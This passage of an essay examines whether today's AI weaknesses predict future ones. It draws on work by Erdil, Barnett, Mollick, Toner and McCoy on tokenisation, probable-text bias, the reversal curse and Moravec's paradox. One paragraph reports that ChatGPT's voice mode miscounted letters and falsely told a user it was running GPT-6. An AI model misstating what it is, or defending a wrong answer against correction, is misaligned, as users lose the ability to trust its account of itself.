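The bridge also illustrates when old weaknesses predict new ones. If developers keep the old pylons and add the same number at random places, a task in the middle of an old 8-metre gap will be in a gap of about 5.5 metres on average, while a task in the middle of an old 2-metre gap will be in one of about 1.8 metres. The old weakness still predicts the new one. If a different training method instead replaces all the pylons with twice as many at random places, both tasks will be in gaps of 5 metres on average, and knowing where the old gaps were won't help predict the new ones.

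The argument against forecasting classes of weaknesses assumes that new training methods mostly replace old ones. In practice, developers probably replace some methods and add to others. For example, they added reinforcement learning to models that they still train first on text, so weaknesses that come from the text may persist even if the later stage changes.

### Why developers fix the weaknesses that people name

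Erdil expected developers to fix famous puzzles, but neither he nor Barnett had measured how often this happens. In late 2025, Ethan Mollick described a broader version of this process in *The Shape of AI*, in the newsletter One Useful Thing. He borrowed the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one technical or social problem that holds back a whole system. Mollick thinks AI companies concentrate on such problems, and gives mathematics as an example of an ability that improved rapidly once it became an obvious barrier.

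Slide presentations are another of Mollick's examples. Models could already summarise a book and choose what to put on each slide, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro could draw a whole slide as a picture with legible text, so better image generation improved a task that had seemed to be about office software. To forecast whether making slides would remain a weakness, someone would have had to foresee progress in image generation.

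If Mollick is right, forecasting an important weakness can help make the forecast wrong, because companies can use the same evidence as forecasters to decide where to spend money. But that spending may not fix the weakness. Barnett thought models might stop losing track of long conversations within a few years, but he was hesitant because people had been predicting this for a while and it hadn't happened. Companies also have little reason to do more than patch a weakness in a skill that has no commercial value. The weaknesses that last are therefore likely to be those that remain despite a lot of effort and those that hardly anyone pays to fix.

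Barnett's concession that models will always have "some defect" is consistent with this argument. Suppose AI has ten clear weaknesses at any time, and developers fix each one within a year while critics find new ones at the same rate. A critic could publish ten embarrassing examples every year from 2026 to 2036, even though none of the weaknesses lasted two years. To show that a weakness is a lasting bottleneck, a critic has to follow the same class of tasks over time and show that it holds back useful work.

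### Whether lagging skills will pass the human level anyway

A different reply is that relative weaknesses will stop mattering once AI is good enough. *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, describes a widely shared sketch of this idea by the writer Tomas Pueyo. A circle represents human ability, and an irregular shape inside it represents AI. As the AI shape grows, parts of it extend beyond the circle while other parts of the circle remain uncovered, and people wonder how AI can fail such easy tasks. Eventually, in the sketch, the AI shape is still irregular but covers the whole circle and extends far beyond it, meaning that AI is better than people even at its weakest tasks.

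Even if this is true, a class of tasks could still lag by decades. Suppose the human level is a score of 100, and AI scores 90 on most tasks but 30 on a weak one. If all its scores grow by 20% a year, AI reaches 100 on most tasks in about seven months and on the weak task in 6.6 years, a lag of six years. If the weak task's score instead grows by 5% a year, the lag is 24 years. Pueyo's sketch is correct in both cases, because it shows where AI ends up, not how long each part takes to get there.

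Colin Fraser, who wrote the password puzzles, redrew Pueyo's pink shape as a star. As AI improves, the points grow longer, but the valleys between them stay deep, so parts of the human circle remain uncovered. In another version, he drew human ability as a star too, because people are also good at some things and bad at others.

The measurements are mixed on which drawing is right. The drop in the jaggedness index from one Gemini model to the next supports Pueyo's, although it rests on two tasks. Mollick cites a group of scientists who tried to map AI's abilities and found rapid improvement in reading, mathematics and reasoning but very little in memory. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 AI passed expert baselines on a growing number of bounded tasks with clear criteria, but people remained better at working reliably over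 long tasks, solving novel problems and learning from few examples.

Mollick's main answer to Pueyo is that a small weakness can keep AI from taking over a whole task. In one study he describes, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The work took two days instead of about 12 work-years, and the model was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email the original researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to handle them.

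This shows how a bottleneck works, but it is poor evidence of a cognitive lag. A model that cannot send an email may lack access to an email account. Mollick also mentions that clinical trials need time to recruit and monitor patients, which would still be true if AI matched people at every cognitive task. The gain was also large despite the bottleneck. If a person had to spend 1% of the original time on the leftover cases, 12 work-years would shrink to about six weeks.

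In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave reasons to expect AI capabilities to remain uneven. Her reasons concern the circumstances of a task more than current failures, so not all of them become outdated when training methods change.

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result. Toner contrasts mathematics and code with planning an event or arranging a child's summer camps, which don't require great intellect but are hard to grade automatically. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* made the same distinction within software engineering, forecasting especially fast progress on large tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. This is a good reason to expect hard-to-check tasks, as a class, to lag over the next few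 years. Over a longer period, the forecast is open to Erdil's objection, because a new method might not need automatic checking.

Toner's point about adversaries depends less on the method. Hackers and enemy armies try to make an AI system fail, whereas scientists who use one for research do not. If a model fails on one prompt in 1,000, an attacker who can try 5,000 different prompts has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that makes it fail. Searching this way makes a critic's example misleading about ordinary use, but attackers do search this way, so the worst case matters more than the average here.

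The rest of Toner's case is partly about access to information and physical experience rather than cognitive skill. A colleague who manages the centre's finances has to use several awkward university systems, know which guidance is out of date and know whom to ask for an exception. Putting all of this into a model's input is hard. Toner also notes that some work that seems remote draws on physical experience, as when an older scientist advises a younger one on laboratory equipment over a video call. Both factors could delay the use of AI at work, but only a test that gave AI and people the same information could show whether they would also delay the development of its cognitive abilities.

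Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, so she does not contradict Pueyo about the end point. She also describes an argument that lags will shorten once AI can do AI research, because it could then work on its own remaining weaknesses. She allows that people who expect this might be right. If they are, AI could still acquire some skills later than others, but the delays could shrink from years to months.

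### Why the argument does not imply short timelines

If forecasters cannot tell which skills will lag, they also cannot tell when AI will acquire them. Dated forecasts have erred in both directions. In October 2025, Karpathy said that AI agents did not yet work and would need another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). His estimate of a decade may still be right for agents that do other work. Frey and Osborne were too optimistic about driving. In 2013 they wrote that algorithms were potentially safer and more effective drivers than people, but ten years later they found self-driving vehicles mostly confined to places such as mines, harbours and warehouses, apart from robotaxi trials.

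Erdil's essay estimates a date without naming particular weaknesses. The human brain shows that a system can learn human tasks with about 10²⁴ operations of training, about 10¹⁵ operations per second to run, and the data that a person encounters in a lifetime. Developers can already supply all of this for most tasks, so Erdil concludes that they lack a good enough learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one will take, in total, between the computing that developers have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵ operations, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. With no reason to favour any part of this range, Erdil treats each factor of ten as equally likely.

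If developers increase their total by a factor of 1,000 by 2030, they will cover three of the 15 factors of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% because the whole approach may be wrong. Erdil adds that the real chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. In the podcast, Erdil put it at about 15%, alongside the 30-year median for remote work. So Erdil could reject extrapolation from present weaknesses and still expect a long wait.

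The calculation also doesn't specify where AI will lag, since the missing algorithm could leave it behind people at many different things. Erdil does use the same reasoning to rank broad classes of tasks, and expects AI to reach the human level sooner in scientific reasoning than in perception and movement because evolution gave people less efficient methods for science. The argument therefore leaves room for forecasts about classes of tasks that rest on a cause rather than a list of current failures. It does give good grounds for rejecting the claim that presence constraints will lag in 2035 merely because models fail at them in 2026.

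Some tasks may still lag even if nobody can forecast particular weaknesses years ahead. A change of method can even create weaknesses that nobody had listed. Frey and Osborne's 2013 list of bottlenecks did not include the tendency to write fluently while inventing references. By 2023, they considered such inventions a major reason why companies would hesitate to trust AI with long-standing customers. Barnett and Erdil could both have accepted that example, but they would still have disagreed about how many more such weaknesses there would be and how long each would take to fix.

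## Why language models fail at easy tasks, and which causes last

The cause of a failure is usually better evidence of whether it will last than the failure itself. In September 2026, a video spread of a user asking ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reported that voice mode answered three, spelled the word out correctly, and still gave three as the answer. It also told the user it was running GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so here.

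The employee's explanation suggests that the letter-counting failure in the video came from the design of one product, which OpenAI could change without training a new model. The video alone therefore doesn't show that the strongest models can't count letters. Suppose half of such failures come from product settings or prompts and have a 5% chance of lasting three years, while the other half come from how developers train models and have a 45% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know a failure's cause should give it a 25% chance of lasting that long, and one who does should give it 5% or 45%, depending on the cause.

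Forecasters can also predict a model's failures from those of similar models, without knowing the causes. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) collected the results of 18 models on 2,664 benchmark questions and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model got wrong. Saban grouped these mainly by which models failed them, and most groups mixed questions from different benchmarks, such as ones on factual knowledge and programming. Saban then left out each model in turn and predicted which groups it would mostly fail, using the most similar remaining model. Given one group that the left-out model mostly failed and one that it didn't, this method ranked the first as the likelier failure about 88% of the time.

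So failures carry over between similar models. But Saban notes earlier evidence that such predictions get worse for models stronger than the ones they are based on, and forecasts about future AI are predictions about stronger models. Knowing the cause of a failure can help with these forecasts if the cause comes from something developers are likely to keep, such as the first stage of training on text. How long the cause lasts then depends on whether a remedy exists and whether anyone has a reason to pay for it.

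### Letters hidden inside tokens

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that modern models use byte-pair encoding, which chooses tokens by how often they occur. GPT-4's tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives an identifying number for each token, but the number doesn't show which letters the token contains, so the model has to learn the spelling from other text.

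A model also has to learn a word's spelling many times over. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists versions of "strawberry" that differ only in capitals, spaces and punctuation, and finds that GPT-4's tokeniser uses 22 different tokens for them. Tokenisation is the usual explanation for why models used to say that "strawberry" contains two r's.

The best test is to train models without a tokeniser. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained some models on tokens and others on bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes up one byte, so the byte models receive each letter separately. On CUTE, which tests whether models can manipulate the letters and words in a text, the byte models scored at least 99% at every size from 200 million to 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network). The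 token models' scores rose from 70% to 81% over the same range.

The comparison was imperfect because the byte models had two additions to their training and design that the token models lacked. They also did more computation for their size, since a token covers about four bytes. But the extra computation probably doesn't explain the gap. The largest token model has 15 times as many parameters as the smallest byte model, so it does nearly four times as much computation on the same text, but it scored 18 points lower.

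Giving a model the spelling of its tokens helps less than removing the tokens. Rabe and colleagues added information about each token's letters to the network's input for that token. In a model with roughly 800 million parameters, accuracy at counting a letter in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Accuracy at spelling a word backwards stayed at zero, because both versions wrote the word forwards. A model needs a procedure for using the letters as well as access to them. The voice mode's mistake about "seventeen" fits this, since it miscounted letters it had just listed.

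*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) also provides direct evidence that tokens are only part of the explanation. It tested seven models of the GPT-4o generation on short strings. When the task was to count a letter, the number of tokens in the string hardly mattered, with an average correlation of −0.05 with a correct answer. The true count had a correlation of −0.31, so models did worse when the letter appeared more often. Tokens mattered more when the task was to find a letter's position, and models did worse if the letter was inside a long token.

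*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of tokens from that of familiarity by comparing English words with random strings of the same length. Tokenisers cut random strings into shorter pieces, averaging 1.9 characters, compared with 3.2 for English. Models did better on the random strings in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a clear difference, whereas they should have done worse if unfamiliar text were the problem.

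The weakness has shrunk a great deal. Among the eight open models that Larni and colleagues tested, those with at least 27 billion parameters usually scored 90% or more on four of the simpler tasks, such as giving the length of a word or recognising a palindrome. The best score was 6.75% when the models had to extract the characters between two numbered positions in a text of several hundred words. Few adults could do that without counting hundreds of characters, so it isn't a failure on an easy task.

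Rabe and colleagues found that many models had improved on the "strawberry" question but that recent ones still failed on small variants of it, as we would expect if developers had fixed only that question. A forecast that models will still miscount "strawberry" in 2030 is therefore probably wrong. A forecast that they will still struggle with letter-level tasks in general is a little more likely to be right, because processing text as tokens takes less compute and developers may keep doing it for years. But a model that can write and run a short program can count letters exactly, regardless of its tokeniser.

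### The pull toward probable text

The strongest case of predicting failures from a cause comes from a group led by R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist now at Yale University. They worked out what kinds of mistakes next-word prediction should produce, and then tested for them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, start from Bayes' rule. For a given prompt, a model should favour the answer with the largest value of

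P(prompt | answer) × P(answer).

P(answer) is how probable the answer is as text, before considering the prompt. P(prompt | answer) is how well the prompt fits that answer. If a task has only one right answer, every wrong answer should have a fit of zero, so its probability as text shouldn't matter. But a model only estimates the fit. If it mistakenly gives a wrong answer a small positive value, that answer can still score higher than the right one by being much more probable as text.

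One test used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The message said people's names were "chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded it as "changed for security reasons", which is wrong but a much more likely sentence.

Some made-up numbers show how this happens. Suppose the model's estimate of the fit is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", but "changed" is 50 times more probable as text. Multiplying fit by probability gives a ratio of 0.9 to 2.5, so the model picks the wrong word 74% of the time. If better reasoning cuts the estimate for "changed" from 0.05 to 0.001, the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.05, and the model is right 95% of the time. But if the right answer is 5,000 times less probable as text than its rival, even the better model is wrong 85% of the time. So as models improve, this kind of error should gradually become limited to cases where the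 right answer is very improbable as text.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer is probable text, and better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. They also predicted a weaker effect for the input, with models sometimes doing better when it is probable text. The researchers gave 11 tasks to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3. To vary how probable an answer was, they took sentences from a news service, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and shuffled the words. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

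| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common or probable | Accuracy, rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Answer | 83% | 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Write a message in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

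The effect of a task's rarity was clearest when the researchers tested all 25 possible shifts of the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common online, but fewer than 3% of those that used any other shift. A person who can shift letters back by 13 places can also shift them back by 12. When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

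Tokenization doesn't easily explain these results, because accuracy varied with the answer even when the letters and the procedure were the same. The models could also reliably spell their tokens when tested. As predicted, input probability had little effect on most tasks, but it had a large effect on recalling public figures' birthdays, which a model can't work out from a name it has rarely encountered.

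McCoy and colleagues predicted only that improbable answers would be harder for models, not impossible. They deliberately chose tasks on which models would make errors, so the results don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use. They didn't test people, who also find unlikely sentences harder to process. Most adults can easily reverse a list of words, but decoding a cipher by hand takes some care.

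OpenAI's o1 was a harder test of the theory because it is a reasoning model, trained on more than next-word prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the experiments on an early version, o1-preview. It was still less accurate when the answer was improbable. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Both figures were far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. The model also produced more text while reasoning when the answer was improbable.

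The effect of task rarity mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, a rare version on which the older models had done much worse. The difference came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. The model was substantially better at sorting words that all began with the letter i into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It was also better at decoding shift ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the hidden message was an unlikely sentence. The retest didn't cover input probability.

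This is unusually good evidence about which kinds of weakness last, because developers changed the training method and a prediction based on the part they kept still held. But o1-preview is more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the tests on a leading model of 2026. The most recent related work, *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026), uses small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell gave these models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, but each model consistently favoured some shifts over others.

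This cause supports a forecast about any task whose right answer looks like a mistake, whether it involves spelling, ciphers or another subject. Errors should last longer on those tasks than on ordinary versions of the same work. The theory doesn't imply how much longer, and AI could reach the adult level on both while still doing slightly worse on the tasks with unusual answers. McCoy and colleagues point out that running code avoids the problem. That works for sorting a list, but not for noticing that an ordinary-looking request has an unusual answer.

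### Facts that models learn in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models often can't do this with facts they learn in training. The cause is again next-word prediction. When a training sentence puts the name first, the algorithm makes the description more probable after the name, but that step doesn't make the name more probable after the description.

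To test this, the researchers invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and trained GPT-3 further on 30 rewordings of each. After training on sentences that put the description first, the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts it had learned with the name first, the model gave the right name no higher probability after the description than a random name.

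The researchers also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though the test used only pairs it had got right in the other direction. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which order GPT-4's training text used. Identifying the celebrity is also hard for people, since most adults have never heard of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother. Reversing a fact one already knows is easy, and models could do that well when the fact was in the prompt.

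Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because most facts are rare and may never appear in both orders. To address this, they trained models on each passage forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

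Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined why such remedies work. Ordinary next-word training left accuracy on reversed facts near zero. Training a model to fill in hidden words raised it to between 60% and 100% on three sets of facts, and a version of this training adapted for ordinary language models raised it to between 17% and 99.5%. But if the training never hid the name the model would later have to recall, accuracy fell back to zero. The networks seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. So the remedy works by giving the model practice in both directions, and the model doesn't seem to learn that one direction implies the other.

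Reasoning can also help models get around this problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the leading models had stored nearly all of them but often failed to recall them. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly. The gains were largest for rare facts and reversed questions. For instance, a model asked to name a parent's celebrity child might list likely celebrities and check each one's parents, because it knows the fact in that direction.

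The cause has therefore lasted for three years in models trained only on next-word prediction, but its effect is smaller than in 2023. It could support an item forecast about one obscure fact, because developers are unlikely to fix that particular fact. It is weak support for a forecast that reversed questions will lag as a class, because several training methods already reduce the failure and developers could adopt one whenever they thought it worthwhile.

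### Missing practice and feedback

Some failures have a simpler cause, either too little practice at the task or no feedback during training on which attempts were good. The rare cipher shifts are an example of too little practice. These gaps wouldn't matter much if training on difficult work, such as research mathematics, also made models better at easy work.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested how far training carries over between easy and hard questions. They measured difficulty by how models perform rather than by human opinion. For each of six benchmarks, they took the results of more than 4,000 models and fitted a formula from educational testing:

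P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance.

The researchers sorted the questions in each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty. They trained seven models of up to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. Training on one end of the scale sometimes made a model worse at the other end. Training on the easiest or the hardest questions did not consistently improve results across the whole range.

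Their measure of difficulty was also a poor match for how hard people would expect the questions to be. It correlated with the number of reasoning steps in a solution at 0.49 on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another. Questions from higher school grades were not reliably harder for models. A developer who wants to fix models' failures on tasks that people find easy therefore can't simply train on the questions that are easiest for models, because the tasks people find easy may be anywhere in the models' difficulty ranking.

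Given these results, we can't safely assume that progress on hard problems will fix failures on easy ones, but it still might. The models were small, and they learned from example answers rather than by reinforcement learning. Kordi and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning on only the hardest examples worked better than using all of them. The jump in o1-preview's scores on second-letter acronyms also suggests that training in reasoning can carry over to rare tasks, unless OpenAI included such tasks in the training. OpenAI has not published enough detail to rule that out.

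When a model fails at a task because it lacks practice, how long the failure lasts depends on how hard that practice is to supply. A program can generate and grade a million letter-counting questions in minutes, but it can't do the same for work that is hard to check, such as Toner's example of planning an event. Failures from missing practice therefore support a forecast about a whole class of tasks when good practice is hard to create or grade. When it is easy, a failure mainly shows that no developer has supplied the practice yet.

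### Memory, and learning after training

A language model can hold information in two places, its parameters and its input. The parameters usually stay fixed once training ends. The input includes the conversation so far and any documents or notes that the user or the software supplies. When the conversation ends, the model keeps nothing from it unless the software saves something and puts it into a later input.

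In the reversal experiments, a model can reverse a fact that is in its input, but often can't when it learned the same fact through further training. So a company that trains a model on its new rules can't count on it to use them as flexibly as an employee who has read them. Putting the rules in the input works better, but the input has limited space. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day would take in five million words over 250 working days, or nearly seven million tokens if a token is three-quarters of a word. If a model has room for only one million tokens, a person or a program would have to choose what to keep.

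This can make a model fail at easy tasks during a long project, for example by repeating a mistake that a colleague corrected last week. Longer inputs and better notes reduce the problem but may not remove it, because whoever writes the notes has to guess which details will matter later. The experiments described here don't directly measure how much information is lost this way. They test short, isolated facts on mostly small or old models, so they are limited evidence about how an agent with good notes would do in 2026.

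Difficulty learning from experience may have the widest effects of these causes. Most jobs involve such learning, so if the weakness lasts, its main effect would be to delay most tasks together. We should expect a task to lag behind the rest for this reason only if it depends on such learning much more than others do, as managing the same client for a year does.

### Prompts that hide an ability

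A model can also fail at something it is able to do. McCoy and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to work step by step substantially raised its accuracy on ciphers, although probable answers and common shifts remained easier. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), prompts that spelled out a strategy helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they told the model what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. But with a shift of 10, the same prompts helped Llama 3.1 405B and made GPT-4o worse.

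Reasoning for longer doesn't always help either. Larni and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time without its reasoning mode and 88.6% with it. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, and failure with one prompt is only slightly stronger evidence. A tester should try several prompts, with reasoning on and off, before looking for a deeper cause.

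If a better prompt fixes the failure, a developer can often build that prompt into the product or train the model to do without it, so the failure is a poor basis for forecasts about that particular skill. Until then, the failure may still matter to users, because they don't know which wording will work. It matters more if no prompt an ordinary person would think of brings out the ability, because the model then fails in practice even if it can succeed in a laboratory.

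### Which forecasts the causes support

Identifying a cause doesn't tell a forecaster when the failure will end, and a single wrong answer may have several causes. A forecaster can separate them by changing one thing at a time: spelling the word out, choosing a question with a more common right answer, putting a needed fact in the prompt, or rewording the question. The table applies as long as developers keep training models on text roughly as they do now.

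| Cause | What removes or reduces it | Forecast it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens hide letters | Training on bytes; running code; more capable models also make fewer errors | Class: letter-level tasks, but only for models that use tokens and can't run code |
| Pull toward probable text | Running code; reasoning raises accuracy but left the effect in o1-preview | Class: tasks with unusual right answers, compared with ordinary versions of the same tasks |
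| Facts learned in one direction | Training in both directions; putting the fact in the prompt; reasoning helps in part | Item: an obscure fact that training text gives in only one order |
| Missing practice or feedback | Practice on similar tasks with reliable grading | Class if practice is expensive to create or grade; otherwise neither |
| Limited memory and learning after training | Longer inputs and saved notes help in part | Class: work that depends unusually heavily on long experience; otherwise it delays most tasks together |
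| Prompts that hide an ability | Better prompts; choosing when to use reasoning; passing the question to a stronger model | Neither |

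## Moravec's paradox as a way to name lagging tasks in advance

Tokens and next-word prediction help explain why current models fail, but developers may replace both. With Moravec's paradox, a forecaster could instead use facts about people to name lagging tasks, without testing any model. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement.

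In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. According to Moravec's *The Universal Robot*, reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely.

### Why effortless skills might be hard to copy

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Seeing feels effortless because we don't notice the enormous amount of work the brain does, while arithmetic feels hard because the brain is badly organised for it. A computer therefore needs far more computation to match human vision than to match human arithmetic.

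Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec put a person's capacity for general calculation far lower, at less than one instruction per second.

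Moravec also predicted the order in which computers would master tasks, comparing the tasks to a landscape that rising computing power would flood from the bottom up. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about 50 years.

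Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, similar to a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec expected the robots of 2000 to 2010 to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. He was too optimistic about some of the tasks he considered hardest. They still lag even though this hardware is available, so a shortage of computing power cannot be the whole reason.

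### Erdil's rule about differences between people

Erdil thinks AI lags on some tasks because it lacks good enough algorithms, and that a skill's age alone doesn't show how good the brain's algorithms for it are. Basic communication is old, for example, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that communicating well brings little advantage when the rest of the species does it badly, so selection for it was weak until recently. On this view, a skill should be hard for AI if it is old and doing it better also helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

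Nobody can measure that history directly, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ at a skill. They should differ little if selection has pushed the skill close to the best a human body allows. Erdil therefore expects AI to master a task sooner if the best people are much better at it than a typical person with the same amount of training.

Erdil's main example in the podcast with Barnett is chess. A medium-strength club player has a rating of about 1200 and a world champion about 2800, so the club player should expect to score about one point in 10,000 games against the champion. Erdil said that chess programs needed about a 100,000-fold improvement in computing power and software combined to cross that range. People's brains differ little in size or energy use, so champions can't have 100,000 times the brainpower of club players. Erdil concluded that evolution never optimised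 people for chess, which left room for genes, upbringing and culture to make some people vastly better than others. People differ far less in how fast they sprint or how much food they need.

Moravec's figures roughly agree. Between 1956 and 1997, the ratings of chess programs rose from 800 to over 2,700, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. That is about 270 points per tenfold increase, so gaining 1,600 points would take about six tenfold increases.

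The example doesn't meet Erdil's own condition, though. Champions have usually practised chess far more than club players, so some of the gap comes from training. Almost everyone practises walking, seeing and talking every day from infancy, which could make people similar at them even without strong selection. Erdil said in the podcast that "there are counterexamples" and defended the rule only as a tendency.

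Still, in December 2024 Erdil used Moravec's paradox to predict the order in which AI would take over different kinds of work. Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management relatively early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. Erdil left teachers and pharmacists out of the late group because their jobs, though done in person, need little dexterity.

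### How the rule does on five kinds of task

Recent progress in mathematics and programming fits the rule well. Models were already among the best competitive programmers in early 2025, and Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026, less than two years after Erdil's list. The longer record fits less well. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, but AI became good at research mathematics in general only long after it could recognise objects and hold a conversation. Whether theorem proving came early or late therefore depends on how broadly a forecaster defines it.

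The rule fails most clearly on fluent conversation. Nearly every adult can converse, so people differ less in this skill than in chess, and Moravec placed social interaction among the abilities computers would reach last. Yet chatbots became fluent before robots could do housework. Erdil's fuller account fits this better because language evolved recently, but Erdil wrote it after the chatbots had arrived. Speaking with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra described coding, conversation and essay writing as skills that AI acquired "all in a mush around the same time" from very broad training (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*).

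Vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that people stopped citing it after neural networks suddenly got much better at recognizing objects around 2012 and 2013. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind those networks before Moravec's book appeared, but needed graphics chips to run them. Vision as a whole has not caught up, as the miscounted coffee mugs show, so a forecast that "vision" would lag was wrong about naming objects but has so far been right about some tasks that require looking closely.

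Progress has been similarly uneven in common sense, which Moravec grouped with perception and movement. He joked that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Models can now state more facts about the world than most people can, but they are less reliable at using them. In early 2025, Barnett found that Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, got stuck in a loop because it couldn't work out how to reach the next page, although he thought a language model could have explained what to do if asked. The car wash and tyre questions suggest that this gap remained in mid-2026.

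Robotics is the rule's best case, but even here robots have acquired one old skill before another. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) contrasts this with laundry, which no robot can yet reliably handle from basket to ironing. A running track is predictable, whereas a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it. Running and handling objects both evolved over a very long time, so the age of the skills does not explain why robots could run first.

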